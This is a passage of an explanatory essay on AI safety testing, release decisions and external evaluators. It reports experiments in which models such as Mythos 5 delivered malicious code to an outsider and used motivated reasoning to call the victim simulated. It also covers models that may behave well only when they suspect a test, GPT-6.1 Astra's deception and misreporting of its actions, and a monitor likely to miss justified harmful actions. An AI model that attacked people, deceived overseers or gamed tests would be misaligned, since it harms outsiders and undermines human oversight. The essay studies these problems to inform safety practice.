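After about four added statements about the victim, the model answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even after 16 it still attacked in every run. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition therefore reduced attacks far more than the facts about the victim did. The model's stated belief can't have been the whole explanation for the attacks, so giving models better information may not be enough to prevent them.

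Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models when the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and the model often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI system, although human programmers who use such assistants have the same kind of file. Every clearly invalid argument the investigators found favored the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the task to continue. Less capable models from the same company made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain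 them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning".

They could not establish where it came from. They suspect that training favoured completing tasks, but had no access to the training records that might have confirmed this. This partly supports Amodei's point about repairs, since a replay can show what changes a model's behaviour without showing what to fix. But a developer has the evidence about training that they lacked. Someone at Anthropic could train a version of the model with different rewards and see whether the bad arguments disappeared, without tracing any circuits.

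To see how common such attacks were, the investigators also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four other models did so in 0.3% to 8% of runs, and two never did. Anthropic's successors to Mythos 5 did far better, which looks like a successful repair.

The investigators could not confirm that the newer Anthropic models behave better in general. These models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their conduct than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, so they may behave better only when they suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might attack less often if it took the situation to be real, because in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that the responses it received were fabricated.

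More scenarios of the same kind would not resolve this. Researchers with access to the models' internal numbers could try to do so by weakening the patterns connected with being tested and repeating the scenarios. They would have to understand one small part of each model to do this.

### What a decision to release rests on

Developers have so far released their models without full accounts of their insides. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) bases its case for releasing three models in July on their dangerous capabilities and the safeguards around them. OpenAI treated all three as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and added safeguards that it considered sufficient to minimise the risks. This resembles London's argument about medicines, because a company can know that a model could help with an attack, and take precautions, without knowing how the model would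 do it.

Test results can also be enough to stop a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the model could also fail to describe its actions accurately.

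OpenAI could hold the model back without knowing why it deceived people. A bad test result is a good reason not to release a model, whatever the cause. Developers need better evidence to release a model than to withhold one, because a good result may mean only that the model recognised the test or that nobody tried the right situation. To repair a model and release it later, they also need a way to tell whether the repair worked outside the tests.

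A model can do harm before its release because developers use it inside the company first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's conduct before wider internal use. The most concerning behaviour appeared only after that review, when staff were using the model under monitoring. The institute concludes that control should depend less on pre-deployment tests and more on gradual rollout, monitoring and readiness for incidents. This is sensible, but monitoring requires someone to recognise misbehaviour when it occurs, and persuasive but faulty reasoning makes that harder.

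### What outsiders get to see

OpenAI itself decided to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits the company for this but argues that no private company should decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. Outsiders can share in such decisions only if they have their own evidence.

Until recently, outside evaluators usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June with access to two versions of the model and to its raw chain of thought. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Laypeople should ask what an evaluator was free to examine and report, and in this case the answer is not entirely reassuring.

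Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators cannot learn enough from the finished model. Some of the most serious risks arise when the company uses the model internally, and many depend as much on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, as on the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wanted evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

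In November, OpenAI agreed to a limited version of this. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works. They can publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them, but agrees that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge.

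In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests to find out how well they capture behaviour such as deception. Tests of this type led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. If they miss much of the deception they are meant to detect, a model that passes them may be no safer than Astra.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader task. Six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. They will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out and whether it happens during internal use. OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the limits of their work, so readers can at least judge how much the assessors could see.

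The assessors can investigate all of this without a full account of any model, but they need to know how OpenAI trains, tests and monitors its models, which few outsiders have been able to examine. Apollo's remaining question is whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a separate incident that gives reason for doubt. One of Anthropic's own monitors would probably not have raised an alarm about Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning contained a justification for them.
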